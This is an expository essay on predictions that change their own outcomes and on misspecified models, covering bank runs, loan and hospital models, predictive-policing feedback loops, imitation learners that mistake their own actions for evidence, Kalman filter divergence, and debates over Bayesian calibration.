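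The divergence penalty also fails to protect an agent from outcomes it has ruled out. If *q* gives an event zero probability, D(p‖q) is infinite for every *p* under which the event can happen, so the imaginary opponent never chooses such a *p*. A chicken that considers only Steady and Erratic expects each morning to bring either food or no food, so its worst case is a morning without food, however low λ is.

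A partial hypothesis can do better here, because it can leave open what the man will do besides bringing food. But if it leaves everything open, the chicken expects Murphy to have the man kill it on the first morning, so it never approaches him to eat. To eat, the chicken needs a hypothesis that limits what Murphy can do, such as "approaching the man is almost always safe". Ninety-nine safe mornings would support that hypothesis, just as they supported Steady.

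## What a correct prediction shows when acting on it changes the outcome

In 1948, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a false rumour. Its depositors hear that it can't pay them and rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one collapses. Merton called such a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is false at first, but it leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He added that the prophet will then cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

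Self-confirming beliefs, such as the tribe's belief about its ritual, leave the world unchanged and stay false. The depositors' belief becomes true because they act on it, so comparing it with the outcome reveals no error. But the panic would have ruined the bank even if the bank had been sound, so the bank's failure does not show that the rumour was true.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

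Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that is predicted to be the fastest but stops being so because so many people take it. Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that such effects make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

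Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this argument in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. Let φ(p) be the probability of an event if a forecaster publishes the probability *p*. The forecast is accurate if φ(p) = p. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, an accurate forecast exists if φ is continuous (has no jumps). Since φ(0) is at least 0 and φ(1) is at most 1, a continuous curve must meet the line φ(p) = p somewhere.

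*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a formula for elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If *q* is the favourite's chance of winning without a forecast, then

φ(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)q, where s = 4(p − 0.5)²

Suppose the favourite in an election has an 80% chance of winning if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 80% lowers that chance to about 69%, and publishing 100% lowers it to 50%. But if the forecaster publishes 73.4%, the chance becomes 73.4%. A forecaster who knows how voters respond can therefore influence the election and still be right.

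### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change their own outcomes, which they call performative. In their theory, a model with parameters θ induces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once people start acting on its predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case *z*, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it induces:

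PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one induces. Retraining on those data returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it would itself induce, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a loan. Suppose a bank has two equally common kinds of customer. Without predictions, 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second would repay. The bank gives better terms to customers it expects to repay, which makes repayment easier for them. Each percentage point that its prediction is above 50% raises the repayment rate by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The bank first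 predicts the original rates, then retrains its model after each round. The table shows the results for the first kind of customer.

| Round | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Limit | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The limit is stable and its predictions match what happens, but it is not optimal if the bank measures loss by squared error. The optimal model predicts a 75% chance of repayment for the first kind of customer, of whom 67.5% repay, and 25% for the second, of whom 32.5% repay. Its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Its predictions exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of customer, which increases that difference and makes each customer's behaviour easier to predict. The bank reduces its error partly by causing more customers of the second kind to default.

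### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if this ratio is less than 1. Here ε limits how far the distribution of data moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The least curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

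In the loan example, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.3. Under similar conditions, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. Stable and optimal models are therefore nearly the same when predictions have little effect.

Retraining can fail to converge if the response is stronger or has jumps. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest outcome will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no single stable model exists. Jumps are common in practice because people often use cutoffs to act on predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students qualify for extra help if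 their predicted score is below a cutoff, and their chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model by any method, not just retraining, can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one.

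Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Their analysis uses regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss the best single model would have had on the same data. Many common learning methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds *T*. If the learner saves the model from each round and picks one at random for each new prediction, on average no single model would beat this random choice by more than regret/*T* on the resulting data. This holds however people respond to the predictions.

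In the example with the jump, a learner that retrains on all past outcomes gets closer and closer to predicting ½, while the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. No fixed prediction would have done better on those outcomes. This mixture also becomes optimal in the limit, but a stable mixture doesn't have to be optimal.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn efficiently to make calibrated predictions when the predictions affect only the outcomes, and not the features used to predict them. The 1954 papers had shown only that such predictions exist, and this result gives a practical method for finding them. But calibrated predictions can still be useless. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Forecasts of 0, ½ and 1 are all calibrated, but the forecast of ½ has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible here, while the other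 two have none. Someone who saw only the results of publishing ½ would think that the event was a matter of chance and that no forecaster could be more accurate.

People who have received a prediction may also respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing users may make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from the resulting data.

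### A medical model that harms patients and still predicts well

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict who will live for six months, and decides to treat only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours than on slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

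Suppose the hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing tumours, and 70% of the first group and 80% of the second survive. The model learns these rates. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival rate falls to 30%.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With two groups, it is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the higher predicted chance and the share of deaths that come from the other group.

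| | Everyone treated | Fast-growing tumours untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80/150 = 0.53 | 80/110 = 0.73 |
| Share of deaths with fast-growing tumours | 30/50 = 0.60 | 70/90 = 0.78 |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Withdrawing treatment from the group that was already doing worse leads to forty more deaths, but the model's AUC improves. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and the withdrawal widens the survival gap between the two groups without changing their order. A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted that 70% of the group that lost treatment would survive and only 30% did.

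A drop in a model's accuracy doesn't show whether acting on its predictions helped or harmed patients. Suppose a hospital treats nobody at first, and 30% of high-risk patients and 80% of low-risk patients survive. It then uses a model to find the high-risk patients and treats them, which raises their survival to 70%. The model's survival predictions for that group are now 40 points too low, and its AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.57. If the hospital judged the model by accuracy alone, it might abandon a policy that was saving 40 lives per 100 high-risk patients.

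The first hospital might also respond to the poor calibration by retraining the model. The new model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors would keep withholding treatment, and 30% would survive. The model would then be stable and calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, and neither check would reveal the harm. To find it, someone would have to compare current survival with survival before the hospital first used a model.

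van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about models that stay calibrated throughout. In their setting, there are two groups of patients, and doctors treated either everyone or nobody before they had the model. The change in a group's survival is the change in its treatment multiplied by the effect of that treatment. If the same predictions are calibrated before and after doctors start using them, survival has not changed in either group. So for each group, either the doctors treat it as before or the treatment makes no difference. A model that passes both checks has therefore had no effect on survival.

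Hospitals should check how a predictive model affects patients as well as how accurate it is. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

A prediction can also change the record of events without changing the events themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas where it predicts the most crime, then updates its predictions with the crimes those officers discover. Crimes that the officers would have discovered in other areas, if sent there, never enter the data.

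An urn of red and black balls can model predictive policing in two areas, with one colour for each area. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The proportion of each colour in the urn is the system's estimate of that area's share of crime.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The proportion of balls of each colour will eventually settle down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 100%. The system can end up predicting that one area has nine times as much crime as the other when they have the same amount. If a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100%, although that area has only 52.4% of the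 crime. Each discovery there makes the next patrol more likely to go there, so the small difference in crime rates compounds.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, using estimates of drug use. If patrols had been allocated in proportion to crime, 56.7% would have gone to the first district, but in the urn model all of them eventually went there. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions fluctuated widely from run to run and did not converge to the right share.

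Reports from residents help because they enter the data regardless of where the police are. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as the crimes officers discover, then by the paper's equation the area with 52.4% of the crime gets 53.6% of the patrols, which is a small error. But Ensign and colleagues stress that reporting may depend on where the police go, and that reporting rates vary by area and type of crime.

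"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Each area then contributes data in proportion to its crime rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations with this correction, the urn model converged to about the right proportion, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it.

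This remedy works because the probability that the system would send police to each area is known. It doesn't correct for officers who overlook more crime in one area than in the other. It also can't recover data from an area that the police never visit.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

The patrol system treats each discovery as evidence without allowing for its own part in producing it. A system that learns by imitation can treat its own action as evidence even before it observes a result. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which don't include what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always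 finds the prize.

The model now has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by picking one at random, say the first. In its training data, the prize was always in the box that was opened, so after picking the first box it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the real chance is one half. It would have assigned the same probability to the second box if it had picked that one.

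The error comes from applying Bayes' rule to the wrong kind of event. Let θ be the location of the prize, *a* the choice of box and *o* what is inside. For an observer watching the expert,

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is there because the expert's choice depends on θ. The model's own choice doesn't, so the model should leave this factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

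The notation do(a), from the study of causation, marks the action a as an intervention, meaning that the system brought it about independently of θ. The model can then learn from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

Results alone may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that lever 3 is the best by three. But if the imitator treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the odds double after a loss.

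In one of the three published runs, this imitator pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In another, it settled on a different bad lever, and in the third it found the best one. In all three runs with the corrected rule, the imitator was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

Language models can mistake their own guesses for evidence, because they predict each word from the preceding text, including text they wrote themselves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the name with more confidence.

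Treating one's own actions as interventions requires knowing what causes what, including which hidden facts guided the expert. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a model to do this without writing out those causes, but their method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can say what they would have done at each step. In 2021 they considered learning this from recordings alone an open problem. Treating actions as interventions is also often unnecessary, because a model that can observe enough of the situation can work out what the expert knew.

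Douglas and colleagues prove that the delusion also disappears if the model repeatedly retrains on its own actions and their results. In the boxes example, its records would soon include many frogs, and it would learn that its choice is not evidence of where the prize is. This supports the view that acting exposes errors, but only if the results enter the training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that generates a lot of text and then trains on it will only confirm its biases.

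A model's actions can also mislead it about what kind of agent it is. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that imitates these winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win. Each time the model retrains on its own wins, its odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

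### Does a self-fulfilling prediction count as knowledge?

People know many things about the future because they will make them true. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with the record kept by a detective who follows him around the shop. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. Yet he can know what he is going to buy without observing himself.

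Financial markets provide another example. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's finding that the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) A trader who expected prices to follow the formula because others were using it had a true belief and a good reason for it.

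The depositors in Merton's story expected the bank to fail because they falsely believed it was already insolvent. Most philosophers deny that a true belief is knowledge if it depends on a false one in this way. A newspaper editor who knew that the bank was sound, but that readers would panic at a forecast of its failure, could know that publishing the forecast would ruin it. The editor and the depositors would both correctly predict the bank's failure, but the outcome would support only the editor's reasons.

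A more serious difficulty is that opposite predictions may each make themselves true. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of sound banks that will fail in a year, and a forecast of *p* leads to a failure rate of φ(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are then all accurate. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 55%, then 57% of the banks fail, and it raises its next forecast to match. After seven corrections it forecasts 98%. If it had started at 45%, it would have reached 2%. The newspaper corrects its forecasts honestly and ends up nearly right in both cases, although the banks are equally sound.

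*FixDT*, an essay on decision theory, proposes that an agent in this position should consider only the forecasts that would be accurate if it made them, and choose the one with the best consequences. Here that would be a forecast of no failures. But *FixDT* also argues that such an agent may be able to learn only some of the accurate forecasts. When the agent forecasts a probability near 0 or 100%, the actual probability is even closer to that extreme, so experience moves its forecasts toward the extreme. When it forecasts a probability near 50%, the actual probability is further from 50% than the forecast, so experience moves its forecasts away from 50%, even though a forecast of exactly 50% would be accurate. The forecasts it learns can also be the ones with the worst consequences.

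A news organisation might therefore want to publish lower probabilities than it believes, to prevent panics. *FixDT* objects that these would no longer be honest, and that readers who noticed would adjust them back up.

It seems reasonable to say the newspaper knows how many banks will fail if it has good evidence of how readers respond to forecasts like its own. But its accuracy doesn't show that the banks were unsound, or that a different forecast would have been wrong. To find out what other forecasts would do, the newspaper would have to publish some of them. In *Introspective Forecasting*, Michael identifies conditions under which a learner can allow for the effects of its own predictions with a method similar to a randomised trial. If the newspaper tried this with bank failures, some of its experimental forecasts could ruin sound banks.

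## Whether a system can tell from its own data that its model has failed

The newspaper could find nothing wrong in its own records, but many false models produce errors that show up in a system's data. Some produce residuals that are too large or that keep the same sign, and routine monitoring will find them. Others pass every check the system runs and still conflict with data it has but doesn't examine. Still others agree with everything the system could observe with its own sensors and actions, so no analysis of those observations can show that they are false.

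### A filter that misses a drift

A filter is a procedure that estimates a quantity from a series of noisy measurements. Suppose a filter assumes that the quantity is constant and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Its best estimate is the average of all the measurements so far, which it can update one measurement at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + (measurement − old estimate)/n

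Here *n* is the number of measurements, and the part in brackets is the residual. The filter reports an uncertainty of 1/√n.

Now suppose the quantity really rises by 0.01 at each step. The average lags behind because it gives old measurements as much weight as new ones. The table leaves out the random effect of the noise.

| Step | True value | Estimate | Error | Reported uncertainty | Weight of newest measurement |
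|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.316 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 5.005 | 4.995 | 0.032 | 0.1% |

After 1,000 steps the estimate is off by 5.0, but the filter's calculated uncertainty is 0.03. The measurement at step 1,000 is typically 5 units above the estimate but raises it by only 0.005. If the drift stopped there, the filter would need another 1,000 measurements to halve its error, and about 99,000 to reduce it to 0.05.

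The drift is detectable much earlier in the residuals. If the model were right, they would scatter around zero, and the average of 100 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Between steps 101 and 200 they average about 0.75, more than seven standard deviations from zero. At step 200, the estimate is only 1.0 away from the truth. A drift a hundred times slower would probably go undetected for the first 1,000 steps, but by then it would have caused an error of only 0.05.

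In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a general version of this method for quantities that change according to known equations, and NASA engineers adapted it for navigation in the Apollo programme. The standard Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty from its model alone, without using the residuals, so the reported uncertainty shrinks on the same schedule however badly the predictions fail. Engineers who used the filter to estimate orbits in the 1960s found that its estimates could move far from the true values while the reported uncertainty kept shrinking, and they called this divergence.

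One remedy was to model the quantity as changing slightly at random, which stops the weight of new measurements from falling towards zero. In the example above, a constant weight of 10% would reduce the lag to 0.09, but noise would never average out and would cause a typical error of 0.23. Another remedy was to monitor the residuals. In 1970 Raman Mehra proposed testing whether they were correlated with one another, since earlier residuals don't help to predict the next one if the model is correct.

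### Data that the system has but does not examine

A check on residuals can find only the patterns it tests for. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), discusses a forecaster who treats a series of events as independent, each with the same unknown probability. Suppose he forecasts rain in a place where 80% of wet days are followed by another wet day and 80% of dry days by another dry day. Half of all days are wet, so his forecasts settle at 50%. They are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days for which he forecasts 50%. But he could discover his error from the data he already has by looking only at the days after rain, 80% of which were wet.

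An investor in Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) underestimates how risky her investments are, and the spread of her returns contradicts her model. But if she tries to match only the average return, she can still keep the model after comparing it with similar ones.

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains why people don't examine data that would contradict their model. They attend to what the model implies is useful, and it often implies that such data are useless.

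The main example is a patient who takes a cold medicine that does nothing. Half of all colds end quickly whether or not they are treated, but she is certain that only 20% of untreated colds do. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and learns that half of them end quickly. If a quick recovery is worth 10 to her and the medicine costs 2, she values each dose at 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3 and keeps buying it, although she loses 2 on every cold she treats.

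The patient has access to enough evidence to find her mistake, because Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that she can also observe an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice. Twenty untreated colds would include about ten quick recoveries, but under her model, the probability of ten or more is only 0.3%. She doesn't count them because she thinks she already knows the recovery rate for untreated colds. If she had merely been unsure of that rate, she would have tracked it and discovered the error. Someone who starts out knowing less can therefore end up better informed, and Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give this as one reason why a fresh perspective is valuable in an organisation.

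"Channeled Attention and Stable Errors" calls an error attentionally stable if the data a person notices never become overwhelmingly less probable under her model than under the true one. The paper proves that, for any false model, a person can pay enough attention by the model's own standards and still never notice an event she considers impossible. For example, someone who believes that all doctors agree will consult only one, so she never discovers that they disagree.

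Categories that are too coarse are more likely to persist than categories that are too fine. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes that customers behave differently on Mondays and Tuesdays will keep separate records and discover that they match, but one who wrongly treats the two days alike has no reason to separate the records. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also cite the economist Steven Levitt's study of a bagel seller who set poor prices for years, a mistake Levitt found in the seller's own data.

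The theory depends on the person giving the truth a probability of exactly zero. If she gave it even a slight probability, and attention took no effort, she would eventually find the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues defend the assumption as a simplified way to describe people for whom attention always takes some effort, but concede that it may be implausible for anyone to ignore so much.

### Whether a rival model can displace a false one

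Data count against a model when another model makes them much more probable. Low probability alone is not enough. Any exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely improbable if the coin is fair, but nobody stops believing a coin is fair for that reason.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that compares its model with a rival in this way. The agent acts on one model at a time and keeps track of the Bayes factor:

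λ = P(data | rival) / P(data | current model)

Each probability is an average over the model's possible parameter values, weighted by their priors. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor λ rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if λ falls below 1/α. Statisticians often treat a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence. A model persists if there is some chance that the agent eventually settles on it permanently.

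Ba proves that a false model can persist against every rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model has some chance of settling into. The result assumes the agent starts with a suitable prior, but it holds for any threshold above 1. Without such an equilibrium, a model can't persist against every rival even if the threshold is high, because the evidence against it keeps growing.

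Her example is an artist whose average sales equal (effort + talent) × demand. His effort *a* can be 0, 1 or 2 and costs him *a*(*a* + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is certain that his talent has a different value, and he infers demand from his sales.

| Believed talent | Effort | Average sales | Demand he infers | Effort he chooses next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
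| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The underconfident artist alternates between efforts of 1 and 2. No single value of demand explains his sales at both, so he eventually switches to the correct model, however reluctant he is. The overconfident artist stops making an effort, like the overconfident worker who reduced hers. His model then predicts his sales perfectly, so a correct model can't predict them any better.

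He might still switch before his beliefs settle, depending on his prior. Suppose he makes no effort from the start, and his prior gives probability *w* to a demand of 1. That value predicts his sales exactly as the truth does, so his model gives his sales record at least *w* times the probability that the true model gives it. The Bayes factor in favour of the true model therefore never exceeds 1/*w*. If α is 20 and *w* is more than 5%, he never switches to the true model, even with unlimited data. Ba shows that *w* > 1/α is also the general condition for a model with such an equilibrium to have a chance of being retained against every possible rival.

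For the same reason, a simple false model can outlast a complicated true one. Suppose a correct model has 100 possible parameter values and starts by giving each a probability of 1%. If the agent's actions produce results that a simpler false model predicts as well as the true value does, the simple model can end up with odds of a hundred to one in its favour, because the correct model put 99% of its prior on the other values. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) describes a reader whose model allows the truth about politics to lie on the left, on the right or in the middle, where it actually lies. If she starts out nearly certain that it lies on the left, she will almost certainly switch to a model that allows only left and right.

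A small change in the right direction is enough to show that a model without a self-confirming equilibrium has failed, because a mixture of 99% of the current model and 1% of the truth already predicts better. But agents often consider only rival models that share their basic assumptions. For example, a seller who assumes that demand falls in a straight line may only compare one line with another. Ba shows that a model can then persist even if it keeps predicting badly, provided that nearby models of the same form do no better.

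These results also depend on how the agent compares models. If it scores each model using the parameter values that fit best in hindsight, a rival that includes the current model as a special case always fits at least as well. Ba proves that under this rule, sufficiently flexible rivals can replace any model, even the correct one. Making it easier for a system to abandon false models also makes it abandon true ones more often.

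Doubting every model does not remove the problem either. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines a steady state for players who suspect that all their models are wrong and therefore choose cautiously.

### An error that no test on the system's own data can reveal

The overconfident artist could discover his error by working harder for a while. At an effort of 1, his model predicts sales of 3, but he would sell 4. Other systems have no action that would reveal their errors.

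Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads 3 degrees low. The thermostat heats the room to 23 degrees, where the sensor reads 20, and holds it there without registering an error. If it experiments by warming the room 2 degrees, the reading also rises 2 degrees, as its model predicts. By Sutton's verification principle, it can't maintain its knowledge of the room's temperature without help.

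A second measurement would reveal the fault, provided it doesn't share the first one's error. The simplest is another thermometer in the room, but an accurate outdoor sensor would also work, because the heating power a room needs is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 3 degrees outside and the indoor sensor reads 3 degrees low, the thermostat calculates a difference of 17 degrees when the real one is 20. If the outdoor temperature falls to −7, it calculates 27 when the real difference is 30. It therefore predicts that the room will need 59% more power, but the room needs only 50% more. This shows that something is wrong, though it could be a sensor or the assumption about heat loss. If the outdoor sensor also reads 3 degrees low, the errors cancel, the prediction is correct, and the fault stays hidden.

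Statisticians call hypotheses non-identifiable if the available data cannot distinguish them. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who hears only the results of coin tosses and has to say whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian can remain appropriately uncertain in such cases. If a thermostat gave a 5% probability to a sensor fault that its readings could not distinguish from normal operation, that probability would stay at 5% whatever the readings were, and the thermostat could predict this in advance.

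### Whether a Bayesian can expect to be wrong

In many other problems, Bayesian reasoning leaves no room for this modesty. Dawid's theorem concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day for the next, knowing all the earlier results. Someone then chooses which days to check, using any rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of the day in question. Among the days chosen up to day *k*, let *p_k* be the proportion on which it rained and *π_k* the average forecast. If the rule chooses infinitely many days, then with probability one according to the forecaster,

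p_k − π_k → 0

The proof uses the fact that, by the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's forecast error averages zero whatever happened before. Over enough days the errors must cancel out, so the forecaster is certain of being calibrated on every such selection of days. The man who treats rain as independent from day to day is therefore certain that he would pass the check on days after rain, even though he would fail it.

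Dawid also considers a forecaster who gives a median for each day's highest temperature, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Suppose 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed these medians. The chance of at least 80 doing so was less than one in a billion under the forecaster's own probabilities. The forecaster must still attribute the result to luck and consider the next median as likely to be too high as too low.

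This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. Dawid concludes that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities the way engineers treat a medical diagnosis system, using them while they seem to work and modifying them when they clearly fail. He admits that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards and is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

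Dawid doubted that any prior could be immune to miscalibration, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any forecaster, one can describe a world where events depend on the forecasts in a way that makes them wrong. In Oakes's construction, rain has an 80% chance whenever the forecast is 30%, and a 20% chance whenever the forecast is 80%. The chance of rain jumps at a forecast of 50%, so no forecast is accurate. An accurate public forecast is guaranteed to exist if the response is continuous, which rules out such a jump.

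Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He argued that a complete prior already specifies how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, including a long run of failures, so the forecaster has no reason to change it when one of those records occurs. He also pointed out that nobody could write down such a prior. But systems that act have to use priors that someone could write down, and the few hypotheses in those priors do not cover every way of failing. For these systems, Dawid's advice amounts to the residual check that engineers added to the Kalman filter.

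The theorem also requires the forecaster to see every outcome. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) finds that without this feedback, a Bayesian expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if he regards them as independent. A system that sees only the results of the actions it takes may therefore have less reason, even by its own standards, to trust its forecasts about the actions it does not take.

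Belot extends the objection from calibration to truth. He imagines an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the sequence will eventually repeat some block of digits forever. Any finite record is compatible with either answer. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would bring its probability of repetition to at least 50% and others would bring it below 50%. An adversary can always fool such an agent by endlessly alternating between digits that push the probability up and digits that push it down.

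Belot objects that Bayesians give their own failure a probability of zero. He doesn't object to the failure itself, since no method succeeds on every sequence. He proves that open-minded agents fail on "typical" sequences, meaning all except a set that is negligibly small in a topological sense, yet are certain they won't see one. Belot calls this arrogance, or "orgulity", and counts it as a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart describe the intuition behind his argument, that the confidence rationality demands should depend on how hard the question is.

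Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that the certainty concerns only the infinite limit. After any finite number of observations, a Bayesian can still assign a substantial probability to being wrong. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time but has no idea which side. It is certain that it will eventually learn the answer, but it also calculates a 14% chance that the majority of the first nine tosses will point to the wrong side.

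In 2016 Adam Elga pointed out that Belot's argument assumes countable additivity, which requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this requirement, an agent can divide its belief equally between the hypothesis that the data come from a fair coin and a hypothesis under which the 1s eventually stop, but every finite record is as probable as it would be with a fair coin. No finite record would change the agent's mind, and it would know this. Countable additivity rules out the second hypothesis, because if the 1s are certain to stop eventually, the chance that they have already stopped must approach 100% as time passes. However, agents that drop the requirement can also become ever more certain of something false.

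Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that Belot's objection works against agents with precise probabilities but not against those that use a set of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesian agents do. Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues objected in 2018 to Belot's sense of "typical". In a sequence typical in this sense, the proportion of 1s keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, so it is unclear why anyone should expect one.

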